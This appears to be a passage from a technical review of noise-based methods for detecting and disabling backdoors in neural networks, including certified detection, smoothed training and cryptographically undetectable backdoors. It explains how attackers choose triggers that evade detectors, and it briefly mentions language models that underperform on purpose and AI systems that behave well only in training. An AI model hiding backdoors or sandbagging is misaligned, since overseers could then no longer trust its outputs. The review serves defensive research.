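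| Yield sign | 0 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Average | 11 | 13 | 11 | 65 |

Here s is 0.65. In a clean network, most of the votes on each sign's images would be for that sign, the averages would all be near 25%, and s would be close to its minimum of 1/K. The backdoored network differs because every clean image has a triggered version nearby, and some of the clean image's noisy copies land in the surrounding region that the network labels "yield".

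If the noise is too weak, every image keeps its label and s is 1/K with or without a backdoor. If it is too strong, clean networks also drift towards one class. In Xiang and colleagues' method, the tester trains small clean networks and raises σ until, on average, fewer than 10% of the noisy copies keep their original label. This gave σ = 1.15 for traffic signs, 0.39 for photographs of house numbers and 1.14 for CIFAR-10. The noise is very strong, since with ten classes a network that ignored the picture would also keep 10% of the labels on average.

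### Setting the threshold

Clean networks can have values of s far above the minimum. In one experiment by Xiang and colleagues, 20 clean house-number networks averaged 0.445, with a standard deviation of 0.125, although the minimum for ten classes is 0.1. The tester therefore trains N clean networks of the same architecture, called shadow models, on the small clean set for comparison. Xiang and colleagues usually trained 100 shadow models, using 5,000 reserved images.

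CBD then applies conformal calibration, which relies only on ranks. If the suspect network were clean and behaved like the shadow models, its s would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The p-value is

p = 1 − (1 + number of shadow models with a smaller s) / (N + 1)

and CBD raises an alarm if p is 0.05 or less. With 100 shadow models, this means that the suspect's s must exceed at least 95 of theirs. A clean network would manage that in six of the 101 places, or 5.9% of the time.

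The suspect network has usually trained on much more data than the shadow models. This should reduce false alarms, because poorly trained networks tend to have a larger s, which raises the threshold. Xiang and colleagues prove a limit on the false positive rate, assuming that a shadow model's s is at least as likely to exceed any given value as a real clean network's s. The assumption held on all four of their datasets. With 100 shadow models, the limit is about 10% or lower in 95% of calibrations.

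A high threshold also makes CBD miss backdoors, so the tester may treat the highest shadow values as outliers. If the tester discards the top 20 of 100, the suspect model has to exceed only 76 shadow models. The average limit on the false positive rate then rises from 5.9% to about 25%.

Poisoning also makes the target class larger, which might raise s even without a backdoor. To check this, Xiang and colleagues trained 20 clean house-number networks on data in which one class had 4,400 extra images and the others had 3,000 each. Their average s was 0.429, slightly below the 0.445 of networks trained on equal classes, a difference well within chance.

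### Why some backdoors must raise the alarm

The proof runs the half-space argument behind the certified radius in reverse. It begins at the triggered image, where the target class has a share π of the votes (the trigger robustness), and moves back to the clean image. If the trigger has an ℓ2 size of Δ, the target class must have at least this share of the votes around the clean image:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ )

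| Trigger size, Δ/σ | π = 0.80 | π = 0.95 | π = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 4.5 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

With π = 0.95, a trigger of size σ means the target class must have at least 74% of the votes around a clean image. For a trigger of size 4.5σ, the minimum is only 0.2%, which is too little to distinguish the network from a clean one.

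Now let π be the lowest trigger robustness among the K test images and Δ the largest trigger size. The target class then has at least the calculated share for every image, so its average share is at least that high, and so is s. If S is the value that s must exceed to raise an alarm, detection is certain when

Δ < σ [ Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(S) ]

With σ = 1.15, S = 0.5 and π = 0.95, CBD is guaranteed to detect any trigger smaller than 1.9. The condition doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like or how the attacker trained the network. But the least favourable image sets the limit, so with 43 classes of traffic sign, one image on which the trigger is fragile can remove the guarantee. Calculating the limit for each image separately and then averaging would certify more attacks.

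The condition also helps resolve the disagreement between Erichson and colleagues and Ren and colleagues over whether input noise pushes a backdoored network towards the target class. If the trigger is small and survives the noise, the proof shows that the noise must push the network that way. If the trigger is several σ in size, or the noise destroys it, the proof is consistent with either result.

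### How many attacks the guarantee covers

Xiang and colleagues planted 50 backdoors for each of four datasets, using triggers with random elements and an ℓ2 size of at most 0.75. On a 32 by 32 photograph, a trigger of size 0.75 changes each value by about 3.5 brightness levels on average. They poisoned 8% to 15% of the training images and kept only networks in which the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. Because they knew each trigger, they could measure π and Δ and count how many attacks met the condition. They repeated the experiment with triggers of size 0.75 to 1.5. The table gives percentages.

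| | Certified, up to 0.75 | Detected, up to 0.75 | False positives | Certified, 0.75 to 1.5 | Detected, 0.75 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98 | 100 | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| House numbers | 84 | 100 | 0 | 76 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 98 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet | 40 | 72 | 10 | 28 | 84 |

These are the best results over a range of noise levels and outlier settings, so a tester who had to choose both in advance might do worse. Every attack that met the condition raised the alarm, as expected. Larger triggers were harder to certify except on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues found that a larger trigger is sometimes more robust, perhaps because the network learns it more easily, and this can offset the effect of its size.

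A second experiment used more common triggers and chose σ from the shadow models, as a real tester would. The patch covered 2 by 2 pixels, or 3 by 3 on house numbers. The chessboard pattern changed pixel values by at most three brightness levels, or six on traffic signs. The blended pattern was random speckle at 10% strength. Each cell gives the percentage detected, followed by the percentage certified in brackets.

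| | Outliers set aside | Patch | Chessboard | Blended | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | none | 75 (5) | 95 (80) | 80 (20) | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 20% | 90 (15) | 95 (85) | 95 (35) | 0 |
| House numbers | none | 75 (45) | 100 (100) | 80 (75) | 0 |
| House numbers | 20% | 95 (65) | 100 (100) | 90 (80) | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 50 (5) | 100 (90) | 45 (30) | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 75 (25) | 100 (100) | 60 (40) | 25 |

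The guarantee covers nearly all the chessboard patterns but few patches, except on images of house numbers. A patch of 2 by 2 pixels replaces only 12 values, but it can change each by up to 1, so its ℓ2 size can be up to 3.5. CBD still detects many patches that it can't certify.

Setting aside 20% of the shadow models as outliers improves detection but raises the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 25%. This is about what the theorem allows on average, so the high rate is not due to chance. A tester who screened 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 networks would have to investigate about 250 of them.

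Xiang and colleagues also compared CBD with three detectors that have no guarantee. Neural Cleanse caught 68% of the backdoored networks, with false positive rates of 20% to 40%. K-Arm, which also searches for triggers, caught 83% with a false positive rate of 5%. When the researchers used networks known to be clean or backdoored to set CBD's threshold for the same false positive rate, it caught 89%. But K-Arm caught all the CIFAR-10 networks backdoored with patches, while CBD caught only 65%.

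The published method of counting certified attacks ignores sampling error. It estimates π as the share of 1,024 noisy triggered copies that receive the target class, and uses this share in the formula without a Clopper-Pearson bound. If all 1,024 copies agree, the estimate is 1, Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, and the formula certifies a trigger of any size. At 99.9% confidence, 1,024 unanimous copies give a lower bound on π of only 0.993. With σ = 0.39 and S = 0.5, the largest trigger that can be certified then has size 0.96. Some of the certified percentages for larger triggers may therefore be too high.

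The test needs a moderate amount of computing. Training and testing 100 shadow models for CIFAR-10 takes about an hour on a consumer graphics card, and doing the same with 50 for TinyImageNet takes about 35 hours. The tester can reuse the shadow models for other networks with the same task and architecture. Using ten shadow models instead of 100 hardly changed the detection rates, but it makes the limit on false positives very loose. With two of the ten set aside as outliers, the 95% confidence limit on the false positive rate is about 51%.

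### What a tester can conclude if there is no alarm

If CBD raises no alarm, the network has no backdoor that meets the detection condition on the tested images. The tester knows σ and S, so they can work out which combinations of trigger size and robustness this excludes. With σ = 1.15 and S = 0.5, for example, it excludes triggers smaller than 1.9 with a robustness of at least 0.95, and triggers smaller than 2.7 with at least 0.99.

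A backdoor could still have a larger or less robust trigger. The tester can't check this, because π and Δ describe a trigger the tester has never seen. The certified percentages in the tables are for attacks that researchers chose, and an attacker who knows about CBD can choose a bigger patch. Image-specific triggers such as WaNet's also escape, because they are too fragile.

Xiang and colleagues reply that people or simpler detectors may notice a large trigger. That could help once the network is in use and triggered images arrive, although a Post-it note on a stop sign may not look suspicious. It doesn't help a tester who has only the network and some clean images.

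### Adding noise to the training data

The second guarantee is for developers who train a network themselves on data that somebody else may have poisoned. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) treats training and prediction as a single function that takes the whole training set and one test image and returns a label. Smoothing works for any function, including this one. The developer makes many noisy copies of the training set, trains a new network on each, and lets the networks vote on the test image. If the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise, the noisy training sets look much the same with and without the poison, and the vote can't change.

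Labels are categories, so Gaussian noise doesn't suit them. Wang and colleagues instead kept each pixel and label with probability 0.9 and otherwise replaced it with another value. They used a very small task, training 10,000 two-layer networks on 100 pure black-and-white images of handwritten 1s and 7s. For 36% of test images, they could guarantee a correct prediction as long as an attacker changed at most two values in total across the training images, their labels and the test image.

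The training set and test image together contain 79,284 values. The noise changes about 7,900 of them to protect against an attacker who changes two values. This doesn't cover even the simplest attack in the style of Gu and colleagues, which uses a one-pixel trigger and a single poisoned image. That attack changes three values: a pixel and a label in the training set, and a pixel in the test image. Wang and colleagues describe the method's effectiveness as limited.

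Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise to the training images and leave the labels alone. They treat the training set as one very long vector, so the usual theorem applies to the ℓ2 size of all the attacker's changes together. If r images carry a trigger of size ‖δ‖, the total size is √r × ‖δ‖, and the vote is safe as long as

√r × ‖δ‖ < (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ]

Here pA and pB are bounds on the shares of networks that vote for the leading class and for the runner-up. If σ is 0.5 and all 1,000 networks agree, the right-hand side is 1.23 at 99.9% confidence. The guarantee covers a trigger of size 0.1 in up to 151 training images. A trigger that turns one black pixel white has size 1, so the guarantee covers it in only one image. If the attacker poisons 5% of 60,000 images, the guarantee covers only triggers smaller than 0.022, which is a change of less than six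 brightness levels in a single pixel.

Networks trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so RAB also adds noise to the test image. It generates the noise from a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the network's trained weights, which gives each network its own fixed pattern. The pattern therefore counts as part of the network and doesn't weaken the proof. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding this noise raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

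In the main experiments, Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 networks each for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette. To reduce the computation, they started from existing networks and continued training on very few images (60 digits or 50 CIFAR-10 photographs). All triggers had size 0.1. On triggered images that fooled an ordinary network, certified accuracy was about 24% for digits and CIFAR-10 and 9% to 16% for ImageNette. The guarantee covers only poison in the new training images, so the existing network has to be clean.

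When correct answers don't need a certificate to count, RAB classified about 40% of the triggered digits correctly. A defence that removes suspicious training images but offers no proof classified 57% to 64% correctly. On CIFAR-10, RAB did better than that defence, with 43% against about 30%.

Developers can avoid training many copies of a nearest-neighbour classifier, a simple model that labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. Weber and colleagues found a way to calculate its smoothed vote exactly. Their method certified 33% to 42% of triggered emails in a spam dataset, but fewer than 2% of triggered images.

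RAB can guarantee that a triggered image gets the same prediction from networks trained on the poisoned images as from networks trained on the same images without the trigger. This is narrower than immunity to backdoors, because the triggered image may still get a different label from its clean version. Any false labels are present in both training sets, so the guarantee doesn't cover the harm they do by themselves.

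### Covering the training data and the test image together

Two methods from 2026 cover changes to the training data and the test image in one certificate. One, by Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, uses differential privacy. It calculates a privacy profile for each random step, which gives, for every ε, the smallest δ such that changing the input can't raise the probability of any result from P to more than e^ε × P + δ. Existing software can combine the profiles of different steps, including noise in training and noise on the test image. The combined profile limits how far the votes can shift.

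They apply this to DP-SGD, a training method that limits the influence of each example on each step and adds noise to the result. They also apply it to a simpler method, which divides the training data into N parts by a fixed rule and trains one network on each part. If the attacker's R changes affect at most R parts, a randomly chosen network is untouched with probability at least 1 − R/N. Noise on the test image then protects against the trigger. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, its share after the attack is at least

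(1 − R/N) × Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − R/N)) − d/σ )

where d is the size of the trigger in the test image. With 100 parts, ten of them affected, and p = 0.95, the winner keeps at least 65% of the votes if the trigger has size σ. At 1.5σ the limit falls to 48%, which is no longer a guaranteed majority.

Dividing the data needs far fewer networks than RAB, but each network sees only a hundredth of the examples. DP-SGD lets every network use all the data, but the developer has to train many networks to estimate the vote. Saxena and colleagues demonstrated both methods on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and acknowledge that the guarantees can reduce accuracy. They also found that an earlier certificate based on differential privacy hadn't accounted for several poisoned examples having a greater effect than one, and corrected it for comparison.

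RAB's main weakness is that its guarantee shrinks quickly as the number of poisoned images grows, because it trains every network on all of them. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea address this by training each network on a small random sample of the data, which will usually contain few or no poisoned images. They add noise to that sample and to the test image. They then calculate the divergence between the clean and poisoned cases for each possible number of poisoned images in the sample, and average the results, weighting each by the probability of that number.

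Suppose 50 of 10,000 training images are poisoned, each network trains on 100 images drawn at random, the trigger has size 0.5, and σ is 1. A sample contains no poisoned images 61% of the time and one 30% of the time. The average total variation is 0.23, so the attack can't change any class's share of the votes by more than 23 percentage points. If every network trained on all 50 poisoned images, the same calculation would allow a change of up to 93 points.

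On a task with only 1s and 7s, RAB could certify nothing once 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, while the new method still had a certified accuracy above 45% with 2% poisoned. The attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by up to 1.0, but could not change labels. In a separate test that allowed false labels but no trigger in the test image, adding noise to the labels as well extended the guarantee to 3.5% of the training images. Label noise helped only on tasks with two classes. The method needs 10,000 networks for digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

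Another result suggests that the number of poisoned images matters more than how much each one changes. Once the attacker could change each training digit by 2.0, adding noise to the images gave almost no advantage over random sampling alone. Sampling alone tolerates any change to a poisoned image, because it relies on most samples containing no poisoned images. But a certificate can also cover the trigger in the test image only if that trigger is small.

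### Could the two guarantees together cover every attack?

Xiang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of guarantee might one day together cover all backdoor attacks. Any attack would be either strong enough for a detector to catch or weak enough for robust training to disable.

The first difficulty is that CBD and smoothing over the training data apply in different situations. CBD can be used even if the attacker trained the network, while smoothing over the training data requires the defender to train it and assumes the attacker supplied only a limited part of the data. Somebody who downloads a finished network can use CBD but can't add noise to its training data. Only a developer who trains the network could use both.

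The detection and training guarantees partly complement each other. Poisoning more images tends to make a trigger more robust, which makes detection easier to guarantee and training harder to protect. A larger trigger, however, weakens both guarantees. The 20 by 20 pixel sticker described earlier has an ℓ2 size of about 17. At σ = 1.15 that is about 15σ, so CBD's proof guarantees practically no extra votes for the target class. Adding the sticker to a single training image also produces a change about fourteen times RAB's total limit of 1.23. Random sampling could protect against the sticker if it appeared in a small share of the training images, but attackers in published experiments often poison 5% to 10%.

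If the attacker trains the network, no test can catch every backdoor in some kinds of network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that an attacker can modify any efficient training procedure that meets certain conditions to plant a backdoor while keeping the distribution of the final weights almost the same. A test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the clean and backdoored distributions. If that distance is 0.01, a test with a 5% false positive rate can catch at most 6% of these backdoors.

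This doesn't contradict CBD's theorem. If such a backdoor met the detection condition, CBD would always flag it, and would therefore flag nearly all clean networks too. The limit on false positives rules that out, so the triggers must be too large or too fragile to meet the condition.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes earlier constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues. One uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor from any efficient test that, like CBD, only runs the network and looks at its outputs. Another hides the backdoor even from testers who can read the weights, but it works only for single-layer networks with random weights, and nobody had tried it on a real architecture. Smoothing over the training data doesn't protect against these backdoors, because the attacker does the training.

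The suggestion could still be right for developers who train their own networks on partly untrusted data, but both guarantees would first have to cover much larger triggers. Xiang and colleagues name rotations and whole objects as targets for future work, and Weber and colleagues hope to extend their method to triggers that a simple limit on distance doesn't describe.

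## Which backdoors can noise not find?

Noise can't find a backdoor that needs a close match with its trigger, because random changes almost never produce one. It also tends to miss triggers that noise destroys and triggers that depend on what a picture shows. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test, with or without noise.

### Distance and rarity

Suppose a backdoor responds to a square of nine grey pixels, each with a value of 0.3 in a clean image and 0.8 in the trigger. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 brings any one of them to within 0.1 of 0.8 with a probability of 4.7%. The nine noise values are independent, so the chance that all nine match is 0.047⁹, or about one in a trillion. A tester who ran 100,000 noisy copies would have about one chance in ten million of producing the trigger. The chance per copy is highest at about σ = 0.5, where it is still only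 one in 1.3 billion. For a colour patch, 27 values must match, so the chance is far smaller.

The noise is larger than the change the trigger makes, but it almost never moves the picture far enough in the trigger's direction. On a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, noise at σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 size of about 8, while the patch changes the picture by only 1.5. But the noise is spread over 1,024 directions, so it typically moves a copy only about 0.25 towards or away from the trigger. Moving a copy the full 1.5 towards the trigger takes a draw six standard deviations out, which happens about once in a billion copies.

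A backdoored network is easier to detect if it accepts a loose match to its trigger. If it switches to the target class once noise has moved the input halfway towards the triggered version, about one noisy copy in 740 activates the backdoor at σ = 0.25, and about one in four at σ = 1.15. CBD, the certified detector of Xiang and colleagues, relies on this effect, so its guarantee requires a small trigger that still works when noise is added.

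Ordinary testing has the same weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier and checks it on past customers. The check measures accuracy well but misses wrong answers to rare inputs. If one application in a million activates the backdoor, a check of 10,000 applications has a 1% chance of including one. Adding noise gives the bank more inputs to check, but they are all close to ordinary applications.

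Noise is even less likely to set off a trigger that combines several conditions. If each of three independent conditions holds in one noisy copy out of 1,000, all three hold together in one out of a billion. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure, reports that triggers spread over several branches of a network routinely evade checks that follow a single path.

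### Triggers that noise destroys

WaNet's trigger is a slight image warp that is hard for people to see. CBD misses it because noise destroys the warp. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 networks with WaNet backdoors on traffic signs and 20 on house numbers, and report that CBD can neither detect nor certify such attacks. They then took a majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies of each incoming image. At small noise levels, the trigger's success rate fell quickly, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

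Low trigger robustness explains both results. If only 20% of the noisy copies of a triggered image keep the target class and most of the others return to the correct class, the majority vote gives the correct answer and smoothing works as a defence. But the target class then also covers little of the space around the triggered image, so few noisy copies of the clean image are classified as that class, and a test on clean images misses the backdoor. CBD's guarantee can't cover a trigger whose robustness is below the alarm threshold, however small the trigger is.

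When a trigger is robust, the vote returns the attacker's answer, but CBD can find the backdoor if the trigger is also small. A large robust trigger, such as a bold sticker, can evade the vote and also fall outside CBD's guarantee.

A user who disables a trigger by voting has to run the vote on every input for as long as the network is in service, and never learns from the vote that the network has a backdoor. Comparing the network's label for the original image with the label chosen by the vote could reveal the trigger, as it does for many adversarial examples, but only after the attacker has started to use it.

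### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can also be a kind of object or scene. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) mention earlier attacks whose triggers were green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a striped wall. For their own experiments, they added a group of unrelated images to one class of the training data. A network trained this way might label every flower "truck" and otherwise behave normally.

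No fixed change turns an ordinary picture into a triggered one here, so there is no trigger size on which to base a certificate. Adding noise to a photograph of a ship won't produce a flower either.

Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a network from a supplier and checks whether the supplier planted a backdoor. The authority knows the clean training data and the training recipe. It trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks, runs them and the suspect network on the same images, and measures how far the suspect network's outputs are from those of the clean networks. The table gives the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Adversarial training here means training on images altered by up to 4/255 per value.

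| | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNette, ordinary training | ImageNette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison on test photographs | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Comparison on random images | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SCALE-UP, which multiplies the pixel values and looks for labels that don't change, did poorly even with the best of three sets of images and a threshold fitted to the networks under test. The comparison is a little unfair, because SCALE-UP is designed to examine triggered inputs and it received none. K-Arm searches for a small trigger, which these backdoors don't have.

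Random images worked better than one might expect on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Berta and colleagues noticed that the networks often assigned unfamiliar images in general to the poisoned class, as well as those the attacker had chosen, which may explain the result. But the method needs reference networks trained in the same way as the suspect network, and ordinary photographs worked at least as well in every column. Each column covers only 28 networks, so one extra mistake changes a score by 0.07.

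### Several triggers or target classes

Many noise tests check whether a single class receives too many predictions. Suppose a backdoor shifts each of four traffic signs to the next class, and the last to the first. With noise added, the model assigns 55% of each sign's copies to the next class and 45% to the correct one. Averaged over the four signs, each class then receives exactly 25% of the predictions, so CBD's statistic is at its minimum even though most noisy copies of every sign are misclassified.

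The tester could look at each sign separately, but strong noise also changes most labels in clean networks. If a network has two triggers with different target classes, the noisy copies are split between those classes, and both may fall short of the threshold. Xiang and colleagues exclude such attacks from CBD's guarantee and note that they are difficult to detect even when no guarantee is required.

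### Attackers who know the test

An attacker who controls the training and knows which stability statistic the defender will use can train a backdoor so that the statistic looks normal. Detection rates measured against attackers who ignored the test are therefore best cases for the defender. Evading TeCo made some triggers much less reliable, but evading HTell had almost no downside for the attacker.

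CBD's guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows about CBD. However, it covers only triggers within certain limits, and the attacker can choose one outside them. This is easy if nobody will inspect the inputs.

The tester's main advantage is moving last, because a supplier who has handed over a finished network can't adapt it to a test invented afterwards. Keeping the noise level secret may help too, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the amount or type of noise can prepare a trigger to withstand it. But they point out that an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor that only heavy noise would disable, and noise that heavy could make the network useless on clean inputs.

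### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues formally defined an undetectable backdoor. With a secret key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that the network gives the answer the attacker wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the backdoored network from one trained honestly, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

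The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns testers who can run the network but can't look inside it. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Under this assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to a network from any training procedure, and no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and backdoored networks differ. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones.

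The theorem covers every efficient noise test that only runs the network. If sampling noisy copies had a reasonable chance of finding an input where the two networks differ, anyone could use the test to break the cryptography.

The other two theorems hold even if the tester can read all the weights and the training data, but they cover only networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features. The first assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The second, for ReLU networks, assumes that finding a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard. In both cases the attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. An audit of the data and code would therefore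 miss the backdoor unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

Undetectable backdoors also limit robustness certification. If a training method produces networks with no adversarial examples, an undetectable backdoor for that method would produce a network in which every input has an adversarial example, yet nobody could efficiently tell it from a robust one. So no efficient procedure can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary network is robust. Randomised smoothing doesn't contradict this, because it certifies the smoothed classifier instead of the original network, and it can abstain.

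### Defence without detection

A user might be able to disable a backdoor even if it is impossible to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that smoothing disables backdoors with small triggers. When the trigger is much smaller than σ, the smoothed classifier gives nearly the same output with and without it. If the true answers vary smoothly from one input to the next, the smoothed classifier is also almost as accurate on average as the original network.

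Two of the same researchers later took a less favourable view. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) state that smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. Smoothing works only if the network answers correctly at most points near the input, and an attacker can make that false for any input they choose. Their example is a tax authority that buys a network to screen tax returns for fraud. The supplier keeps a secret list of favoured people and makes the network approve their returns. If the network also approves everything close to those returns, all the noisy copies get the wrong answer, and smoothing gives that same answer. The network's overall accuracy hardly changes, because so few real returns lie in those regions.

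The two positions are compatible. The earlier theorem limits how much a small trigger can change the output, and its accuracy guarantee is an average over all inputs. A favoured taxpayer's return needs no trigger, and errors in one region of inputs barely change that average.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* instead proposes querying the network on inputs that the attacker couldn't have singled out. In an old example from computer science, a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a randomly scattered 15% of its inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels u. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum, without the user having to find out which inputs were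 wrong.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to functions that are close to linear. To find the value at a suspicious input x*, they draw two random points that lie on a line with x*. The two points depend on each other, but each on its own has the same distribution as ordinary inputs. The network is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so its outputs at both points are probably accurate, and a straight line through them gives the value at x*. They repeat this and take the median of the results.

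The extrapolation magnifies errors. Suppose x* is at position 0 on the line and the two random points are at 0.9 and 1.0, where the network returns 4.7 and 5.0. The line gives 10 × 4.7 − 9 × 5.0 = 2.0 at x*. If the second output is wrong by 0.01, the result is wrong by 0.09. With n input values, random points tend to lie far from x* and relatively close together, and the basic method's error grows in proportion to n. But the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to n.

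The paper has similar results for polynomials, where the error grows much faster, and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs. All of these results require the true answers to have a known mathematical form and the random inputs to follow a known distribution. The link between the pixels of a photograph and the word "dog" is far from linear. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and leaves open whether the same approach would work for broader families of functions that are common in real data.

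### When the defender sees the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the network's full description and has to judge one particular input. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that labels each input 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
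3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must give a different answer from f at x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger is essential, because an attacker who could also choose x* could make the two cases look the same.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. The defender draws a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the label of the suspicious input. The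 defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function.

Rarity therefore helps this defender, because a rarer backdoor is less likely to corrupt any of the sampled labels. It hurts a tester who has only clean inputs.

An alternative defence resembles a noise test. The defender picks a random function from those that agree with the suspect one on most inputs, and checks whether it gives the same answer at the suspicious input. In theory, this works almost as well. But it isn't the same as adding random noise to a network's weights, because the random function is chosen for its agreement on most inputs.

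Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is still possible with limited computing time for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. For decision trees on uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to count how many questions an input goes through before it reaches an answer. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any particular answer 20 questions deep, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve an answer that deep.

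The negative result concerns logic circuits of moderate size, a class that includes practical neural networks. It assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The latter scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing at detecting the backdoor, even when given the triggered input and the whole circuit to inspect.

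Their wider interest is in AI systems that might behave well in training and badly elsewhere. They acknowledge that the analogy with backdoors has a flaw, because nothing would force the trigger to be random in such a system. But the defender would have access to the whole training process, which might make detection possible again.

### How refined are real backdoors?

One reply is that real attackers poison some of the training data and don't use advanced cryptography. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. The high detection rates of BAN and HTell, mostly against poisoned networks, also support this.

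However, the gap between theory and practice is closing. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* includes a proof-of-concept implementation as well as a proof. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies cryptographic methods to convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for image recognition. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, obfuscation could in principle hide a backdoor in any network, including a language model, but it remains impractical.

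Another problem with the reply is that an attacker doesn't need a sophisticated method. WaNet evades CBD without any cryptography, and freezing the network's head is usually enough to evade HTell. These methods don't defeat every possible test, but the attacker only has to defeat the ones the tester will use.

The detection experiments can't show how common refined backdoors are, because researchers planted the backdoors themselves. A lack of reported cases would also be weak evidence that they are rare, since the best-hidden backdoors are the least likely to be reported. Noise tests will probably catch some careless or low-effort attacks, but they don't seem sufficient to clear a network whose supplier had the skill and motive to plant a backdoor.

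In that situation, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues recommend checking the training instead of the finished network. A supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, using random numbers it didn't control. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The approach also suits only customers who know exactly what training to ask for, and many customers use a supplier because they lack that expertise.

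## Does the method work on language models?

Randomised smoothing does not work well on language models, but some related noise tests do. A certificate for text covers a few changed words at best, and most of the tests that researchers run on language models have no certificate. Adding noise to the weights has exposed models that were deliberately underperforming, but adding it to the activations has done little to reveal well-hidden secrets.

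### What changes with words

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed list. Adding Gaussian noise to these numbers would be meaningless, because there is no token 5,000.25 and token 5,001 may have nothing to do with token 5,000. Testers can instead perturb the prompt by randomly changing characters or words, deleting parts of it, or having another model paraphrase it. They can also add Gaussian noise inside the model, to the embeddings (the lists of numbers into which the model converts the tokens), the activations or the weights.

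The size of an edit to a text is also a poor measure of how much its meaning changes. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a request, while a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning. If the answer changes after a random edit, the model may be responding correctly to a prompt that now means something different.

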